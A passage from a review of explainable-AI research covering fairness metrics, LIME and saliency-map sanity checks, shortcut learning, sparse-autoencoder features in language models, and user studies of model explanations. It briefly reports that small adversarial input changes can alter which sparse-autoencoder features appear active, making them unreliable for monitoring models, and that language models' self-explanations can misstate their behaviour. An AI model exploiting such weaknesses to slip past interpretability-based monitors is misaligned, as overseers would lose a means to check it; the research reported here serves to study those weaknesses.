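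However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger differences by chance. Someone who treats both races identically and is right 60% of the time, close to the participants' accuracy in all three conditions, would have an expected difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers did not matter, but these chance figures are so close to the reported ones that the study is weak evidence for the charts. The researchers had also generated the charts at random, so they contained no real information about the advice.

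### A transparent rule with unequal results

Dodge and colleagues identified bias by how the model used race. Most formal fairness criteria instead concern what happens to groups. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) count more than 21 formal definitions in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, and two of them are enough to show the difficulty.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, means that the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group:

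P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Equal opportunity, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, considers only the people who would repay, and requires the lender to approve the same share of them in each group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

These criteria can conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, but only 40 of 100 in group B, and that the lender can predict repayment perfectly. Approving exactly those who would repay satisfies equal opportunity, since the approval rate among people who would repay is 100% in both groups. But the overall approval rates are 80% for group A and 40% for group B. To equalise them, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would not.

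Now suppose the groups do not differ in this way, and each has 80 applicants who would repay. The lender approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000 a year and considers nothing else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 80 |
| Approved | 72 | 40 |
| Refused | 8 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The rule is fully transparent, and anyone can apply it without a computer. It doesn't use group membership and always gives applicants with the same income the same answer, but it fails equal opportunity by a wide margin. Perhaps people in group B tend to earn less but also have lower housing costs, so many of them can repay on an income below the threshold. Nobody could discover the failure from the rule alone, because it depends on who applies and which applicants would repay.

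The lender could bring the two rates closer by lowering the threshold for group B. The explanation would then have to include group membership, which many of Dodge and colleagues' participants objected to. Someone who judges the lender by its explanations could therefore prefer the first rule, even though the second comes closer to equal opportunity.

The outcome table is also limited because a real lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate this, or lend to a random sample of them and see whether they repay. Selection rates are easier to check because they require only the decisions and the applicants' groups.

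### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Some researchers have nevertheless treated a low weight on a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, as a guarantee of equal selection rates. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types and identified problems with each.

| Claim about explanations | Main caveat |
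|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and a model that people fully understand can still be unfair |
| They let people report on formal fairness | A low weight on a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal group outcomes |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on a chosen definition of fairness and often on strong causal assumptions |
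| They help people reduce unfairness | Removing the influence of a sensitive feature can make the unfairness worse |
| They inform people's judgments of fairness | Explanations can mislead, and the company that supplies them may prefer harmless-looking ones |
| They improve perceptions of fairness | People also respond to favourable outcomes and empty explanations, so a better opinion may be unjustified |
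| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods give people little help in deciding which predictions to overrule |

The second caveat arises for two reasons. Other features may carry the same information as the sensitive one, as the women's colleges did in Goyal and colleagues' study. The outcome of interest may also be more common in one group than another, so a model that ignores group membership can still select members of each group at different rates.

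The fourth is less intuitive. Students from richer families can pay for preparation and retake an admissions test, so the same score may predict different college results for students from different groups. A model that ignores the group has to treat equal scores as equal evidence, so it may be accurate for the majority and inaccurate for everyone else. Deck and colleagues conclude that using a sensitive feature is sometimes discrimination and sometimes a remedy for it, and that an attribution cannot show which.

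For the sixth claim, they propose a different goal: people should regard a system as fair if and only if it is fair. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it lowers people's opinion of a biased model. Most of Dodge and colleagues' participants did lower their opinion, but the third who accepted the use of race did not.

### Explanations that serve some groups better than others

Explanations may reveal unfairness in a model, but they can also be unfair themselves, by being less accurate for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this gap for methods that explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to imitate it. Their main measure was fidelity, here the share of cases in which the two models agree.

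They tested four such methods on data about income, law graduates' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and recidivism. The largest gap was in the bar exam data. LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model around each case, imitated a neural network about 21 percentage points less accurately for the worst-served racial group than on average. On the recidivism data, no group was more than about one point below average. The worst-served group was not always the minority. Retraining the explanation methods to do better on neglected cases or groups narrowed some gaps, left others in place and widened at least one.

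Such gaps can mislead anyone who uses an explanation to check for bias. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants in each group, while the simpler model that explains it would approve 64% of group A and 56% of group B. The explanation shows an 8-point difference in selection rates that does not exist. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in this difference always equals the explanation's average error in one group minus its average error in the other, which here is 4 − (−4) = 8 points. High average fidelity does not guarantee that the two groups' errors are equal.

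Explanations can also make an unfair model look fair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found that accurate but irrelevant information raised people's trust in a discriminatory model and their ratings of its racial fairness.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that the fairness of explanations is separate from the fairness of outcomes. In their example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group. Although both get the loan, the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more for the other, so they would learn different lessons about how to keep their credit. Popoola and Sheppard therefore propose that among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations should not depend on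 group.

Their definition excludes proxies from the task-relevant features, so someone has to decide which features are proxies. For example, the lender's income rule passes if income is task-relevant, because people with the same income receive the same explanation. If income is a proxy for group membership, the rule may fail. The definition makes it clear that the disagreement is about whether income is a proxy, but does not resolve it.

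The same explanation can be more useful to one group than to another. Every refused applicant learns that they need an income of 30,000, but those in group B may be further below it on average, or have fewer ways to earn more. Popoola and Sheppard require that acting on an explanation take equal effort across groups. They also want all groups to be equally able to understand their explanations, which they say no existing metric measures.

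### What explanations add to outcome tables

Explanations can still be useful for judging fairness. The lender must choose which groups and which outcome to count before filling in an outcome table, so the table cannot reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for. This is the problem of incompleteness again. Dodge and colleagues varied only the treatment of race, but some of their participants also questioned the use of age and juvenile convictions. One wanted the model to consider how long ago a defendant's last offence was. The profiles alone might have prompted some of these objections, since the study had no group without explanations.

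Explanations can also reveal unequal treatment when groups get equal results. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so the effects cancel out and approval rates match. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to predict people's group from their feature attributions alone. If it does better than chance, the attributions differ between groups, and Ferrara concludes that the original model treats them differently. The lender's income rule would probably fail this test because incomes differ between the groups. An auditor would then know to look at income, but would still have to decide whether the lender's use of it was justified.

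The other argument for explanations is that they help individuals contest decisions. The outcome table shows that the lender refused 40 people in group B who would have repaid, but none of them can use it to show that they are among the 40. An applicant who knows that the lender refused her because her income was recorded as 28,000 can point out that the figure is out of date, or that she pays no rent. A defendant who learns that the prediction would have been different if he were white has specific grounds for a complaint.

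American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and according to Datta and colleagues, regulations justify these notices as a way to prevent discrimination. Datta and colleagues also warn that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for this purpose, and that a misleading one can leave people with no way to contest the decision. Deck and colleagues note that even with a correct explanation, people need something like an appeals process.

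## Robustness and reliability: classifiers that rely on the wrong part of a picture

A fair model can still fail when its surroundings change. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built an image classifier with this fault. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The classifier was using snow as a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

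To find out whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions with explanations that marked the parts of each photograph behind the prediction.

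| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot, but the shortcut was also fairly easy to find. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations, and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the shortcut just by looking again.

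An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. On a test set of wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the classifier would have looked very accurate, as the pneumonia models did on patients from the same hospitals.

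### How LIME explains one prediction

The students' explanations came from LIME, the method whose uneven accuracy across groups Balagopalan and colleagues measured. LIME needs no access to a classifier's internal numbers. It only needs to run the classifier on new inputs, and for a photograph it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
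3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are visible, using only a few patches. Its weights are the explanation.

The linear model in the last step is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

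Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for an altered copy z, z′ is a list with a one for each visible patch and a zero for each greyed-out patch, and g is the linear model. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original photograph x. Distant copies so get almost no weight, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood the explanation covers.

In an invented example, a photograph has just two patches, one showing an animal and the other showing snow. The classifier's probability of "wolf" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.88 with only the snow, 0.22 with only the animal and 0.20 with neither. A starting value of 0.20, plus weights of 0.68 for the snow and 0.02 for the animal, fits all four results exactly. A reader can tell from these weights that the animal hardly affects the classifier's output.

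Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on transparent text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. They also noted that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even close to the input, and that the choice of patches restricts what an explanation can express. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no patch can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

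### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already have in mind. They added three shortcuts to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small text tag, stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to judge bone age, they put a hospital's tag on every image in the "pre-puberty" class.

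They then confirmed which models had learned the shortcut by adding it to images that lacked it. If this switched the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time, they counted the model as relying on the shortcut. They counted a model as normal if its predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. The researchers therefore knew what a correct explanation would highlight.

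They tested four attribution methods that produce a map of influential pixels, and scored how closely each map matched one that highlighted only the shortcut. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity, and unrelated images score close to zero. These are the results for hand X-rays that contained the shortcut:

| Method | Tag, model relies on it | Blur, model relies on it | Tag, model ignores it |
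|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag but mostly not the blur. They also highlighted the tag, though somewhat less strongly, in models that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model uses it.

A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where no map can highlight it. For three of the four methods, the maps for these X-rays differed noticeably between the two kinds of model (similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39). But a hospital with a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and no one could tell from a difference that a tag was the cause.

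Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and others did not. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation for models that relied on a shortcut, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

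| Explanation | Did not know of possible shortcuts | Knew of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations raised some doubt, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and normal models also received medians of 3 or 4. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty models. That fits how TCAV works, because someone has to think of a concept before testing it.

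The study did not include LIME, so it does not directly contradict the husky result. It does suggest that the husky experiment went so well because snow is visible and everyone knows it is not part of a wolf. Adebayo and colleagues also tried dividing images into segments automatically, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. LIME's patches would probably have the same problem.

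Whether explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts is still an open question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare these methods and concludes that some may be effective. An automatic method did well with sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026). Researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Because the sounds were planted, the result may not carry over to subtler shortcuts in real recordings.

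A different approach is to look for cases where the shortcut and the right answer disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For huskies and wolves, its first check would amount to comparing two rates:

P("wolf" | snow, animal is not a wolf) and P("wolf" | no snow)

If the first is significantly higher, snow is tested further with specially generated examples. However, this check requires pictures of huskies in snow, and Ribeiro and colleagues' training set had none.

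### Stability of explanations

Even an explanation that concerns the right features can be unreliable if it changes a lot between nearly identical inputs. According to Subhash and colleagues, this matters because people often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to others that look similar. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability with the ratio introduced earlier, searching near each input for the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input.

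If changing the input by 0.1 moves the explanation by 0.5, the ratio is 5. The search covers only a small neighbourhood because very different inputs need not have the same explanation. No particular value counts as good, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods. Some data, such as the yes-or-no entries in the COMPAS records, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the researchers compared real cases that were close together.

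Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution method, gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier. With a small neural network, the explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often disagreed. On images of handwritten digits, slight changes to the image altered the explanations from every method they tried, and LIME's most of all. In one example, slight random noise barely altered the network's predicted probability but changed LIME's explanation dramatically. They attributed this to LIME's use of a few large patches, since a small change to the image can replace one whole patch in the explanation with another.

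Averaging over a wider neighbourhood of the input makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input cannot exceed the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation may then be less faithful to the model's behaviour at the input.

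Whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't may depend on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a classifier that uses both the object in a picture and background noise, where the relevant noise differs from picture to picture. They suggest that someone debugging the classifier may want the explanation to include the noise, while someone studying the objects needs an explanation that leaves it out and is more stable than the model. Including the noise seems right for checking robustness, because the noise is what might make the classifier fail.

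A useless method can also easily achieve a low ratio. If a method highlights the centre of every photograph, whatever the classifier, the ratio is always zero. The explanation is then perfectly stable but contains no information about the classifier.

### Maps that do not depend on the model

Some widely used methods have a similar fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

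People could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several layers. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, soon bore no relation to the original signs.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network cannot have learned what a zero looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The resulting maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model or training data.

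This may explain why guided backpropagation scored highest for finding the tag in the later study of X-rays, and also scored highest for models that ignored the tag. A tag has sharp edges, and a method that traces edges will highlight them whether or not the model uses the tag.

A method that fails these tests may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task. The researchers made pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The original tests may have underrated the method because, in a photograph with one obvious object, even a sound map will mostly outline that object.

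### Features found inside language models

Researchers have since run similar checks on language models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here x is the list of activations, dⱼ is the pattern of numbers for feature j, and zⱼ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any moment. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

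Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the random-weights test on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples, then use that description to recognise where it was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

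In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well, but it mainly reflects the text. Heap and colleagues accept that such a feature may be a correct account of the little that a random network does. The scores don't show whether a feature has anything to do with what the model learned.

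Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and their features worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. In another test, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

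*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an earlier warning of this kind. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

The features are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, and for one model the autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input could alter which features appeared active without much effect on the language model's own activations. They concluded that such features may be unsuitable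 for monitoring models unless researchers can make them more stable.

The features also depend on the text used to find them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two autoencoders for the same small chat model, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. Each captured about 81% of the variation in activations on its own kind of text, but 74% or 75% on the other kind.

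The gap was wider for refusals. Earlier work had found a pattern in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. One feature from the chat autoencoder approximated this pattern so well that it took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to do better. The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text for any of that autoencoder's 32,768 features to represent them. The main failure was that features found on web text mostly missed refusal, although Lee and colleagues, in the example mentioned earlier, cite the experiment as a chat feature that failed on web text. The experiment covered one small model, with a single autoencoder for each kind of text.

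*FaithfulSAE* (2025) calls features "fake features" when they reflect the data given to the autoencoder and misrepresent the model. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that current training methods lead autoencoders to learn shortcuts, which would explain why their features work poorly on new data. If so, autoencoders have the same weakness that people hope to use them to find in models.

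### Stable explanations and robust models

A stable explanation can describe a fragile model. An explanation method might correctly mark the snow in every snowy photograph and keep marking it after any small change to the picture. That explanation is stable and faithful, but the classifier will still label the next husky in snow a wolf. The reverse can also happen. In the dog photograph described earlier, the prediction stayed the same while the explanation changed.

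If an explanation is stable, its account of one input also applies to very similar inputs. If it is also faithful, the model relies on much the same features for all of them. Whether those features will keep working in other settings depends on facts about the world, such as how often huskies go out in snow, so finding out requires data from those settings.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, gathered separately, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on the original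 posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%.

When shown explanations of both versions of the classifier, people without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one. Others started with the worse version and used explanations to help them decide which words were irrelevant and should be deleted. Tests on web pages had shown how badly this version would do outside its original data. The people deleting words never saw those pages, but after three rounds of deletions, which took about 11 minutes in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on them.

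## Usability: an experiment on predicting apartment prices with a simple model

The people who deleted misleading words used explanations to complete a task, which is roughly what Doshi-Velez and Kim mean by usability. Most users of a model instead receive a prediction, combine it with whatever else they know, and decide. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a simple, readable model helps people do this better. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, recording their hypotheses for each experiment before collecting data.

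Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. A linear model also predicted the price, with weights such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and was either clear, with its weights visible, or a black box, with its weights hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions agreed on all but one apartment. Differences between the four groups therefore came almost entirely from how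 the researchers presented the model.

After practicing on ten apartments, participants were shown twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced both.

### Guessing, following and correcting the model

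These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
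| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people were best at guessing the output of the clear model with two features. But showing the weights did not help by itself. People guessed worse when they were shown eight weights than they did with either black box.

On ordinary apartments, every group with a model estimated prices much better than the group without one, but would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. The researchers expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. On average, people's estimates differed from the predictions by $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black box. People did report slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point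 scale.

The last apartment, which the researchers invented, tested whether people would notice a large mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so a participant who saw the problem should have estimated a price well below its prediction. Participants who could see how the model priced bathrooms corrected it less, with average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million in the two groups with clear models, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two with black boxes.

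The other unusual apartment was a real one with two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates of its price were from the model's prediction, but people with clear models made larger errors in estimating the actual price. People with no model made the smallest errors.

A second experiment used 750 new participants and cut prices to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country. The pattern was the same on all three outcomes, and only the small difference in confidence did not recur.

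### Why a clear model made mistakes harder to notice

A person needs to know a model's rule to guess what it will predict, but to notice that the prediction is wrong, they need to look at the apartment and ask whether the rule makes sense for it. For example, someone can correctly multiply three bathrooms by $350,000 without wondering why a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the clear models made this worse. The numbers on the screen may have caused information overload and drawn participants' attention away from the apartment. Participants may also have been anchoring, or staying near a number already in view, because they made their final estimates while looking at their own guesses of the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed its prediction accurately, so their anchor was too high on an overpriced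 apartment. Those with a black box had a lower anchor because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before introducing the model. The disadvantage of the clear models disappeared, perhaps because people had already looked carefully at each apartment. This design also allowed a better measure of how far people followed the model, called weight of advice:

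|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step, so participants had no earlier guess to anchor on. Half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, estimates for the three-bathroom apartment averaged $1.43 million with the clear model and $1.32 million with the black box. With the warning, both averages were $1.27 million.

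This fits the overload account but doesn't establish it. The warning also asked people to consider the unusual layout, which should lower their estimates regardless of why they had been high. Two weights are also not much information to process. Seeing how the price was built up from its parts may instead have made it look justified. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

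They recommended warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the weights until someone requests them. The experiments gave some support to the first two suggestions but did not test the third.

The weights did help the researchers, however, who were looking for a way to make the model fail. They saw from the weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment. Caruana and colleagues were similarly looking for dangerous terms in the pneumonia model. The participants, by contrast, were trying to price twelve apartments. Professional valuers might also have behaved differently from lay people. Participants with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, which may have made them less willing to follow it.

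### Ways to measure usability

Researchers often test whether people can use a model by asking them to simulate it, as in the guessing step. They usually score the answers by the average gap between guess and output, or by the share of correct guesses if the output is a category.

The variant described earlier, in which people must find a change to the input that would alter the output, also tests only their knowledge of the model. An applicant may know exactly what would have reversed a refusal based on the lender's card, even if the lender is refusing the wrong people by using it.

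The time people take to answer is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick answer may mean that the explanation was clear or that the person barely read it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) excluded answers that took less than five seconds from their analysis of response times because they suggested low effort. They also excluded very slow answers because those participants had probably left the computer.

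The most direct measure is performance on the real task, such as the error in the price estimate. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation's effect on this performance its utility, and separates it from plausibility and faithfulness. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. People got 72.5% right when they saw a model's answers with explanations written by a language model, against 48.5% when they saw the answers alone. The model itself got 60%. Perhaps these explanations helped because people could check the argument against the question, whereas a weight of $350,000 per bathroom gives them no argument to check.

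The apartment experiment shows why one measure of usability should not be used in place of another. When people simulated the models, their error was 45% lower with the clear two-feature model than with the eight-feature black box. When they estimated the prices of ordinary apartments, they did equally well with both. On the three-bathroom apartment, they did worse with clear models than with black boxes. A researcher who had measured only simulation would have wrongly recommended the clear model for valuing apartments.

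### How many papers test with people

Few papers on explainability measure any of this. In the search described earlier, Suh and colleagues found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers. Of the 253 papers their search terms picked out as likely to include one, 109 were on topic but had tested nobody. In some of these, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. But intuition was wrong even about a linear model with two visible weights, which is about as explainable by design as a model can be.

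Even the 128 papers with human studies varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with logical flaws. Neither approach tests whether people can predict the model's output or do a task better with it.

The true share is probably higher, since the search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". The search would have missed the apartment-price paper, whose abstract describes "experiments" with "participants" but contains none of the required phrases about human or user testing.

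The total also includes papers that never claimed to help users. For instance, a proof about a property of attributions can be correct without a user study. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, so their count does not show how many of the other 18,001 made a claim that required testing with people.

### Predicting what a language model will do

A language model has billions of weights, too many for a user to add up, so researchers instead test whether an explanation of one answer helps people predict the next. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

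*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the effect of the explanation by having the predictor guess the answer to the changed question twice, first after seeing only the original question and answer, and then with the explanation added. Any improvement counts in the explanation's favour.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people and GPT-4, by then an old model. They made seven variations of each of 50 yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. With GPT-4's explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could be chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant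 detail led people to abandon a correct guess.

In a harder test, Levy and colleagues examined whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning text, the step-by-step working that many models write before answering. The researchers deleted one sentence of the working and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. In a preregistered study, 80 people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about simple arithmetic problems, choosing which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

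One of their examples suggests why. A model working out how far a runner sprints each week wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the original problem, though a reader would naturally trace the statement to that sentence. The sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step; without it, the model turned to something else first. People can misjudge such dependencies and still predict the final answer, so the result is stronger evidence against reading the working as a record of causes than against its usefulness.

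Most larger studies use other language models as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and cholesterol. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

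If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation has added 4 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 20%. The models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37%. But in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

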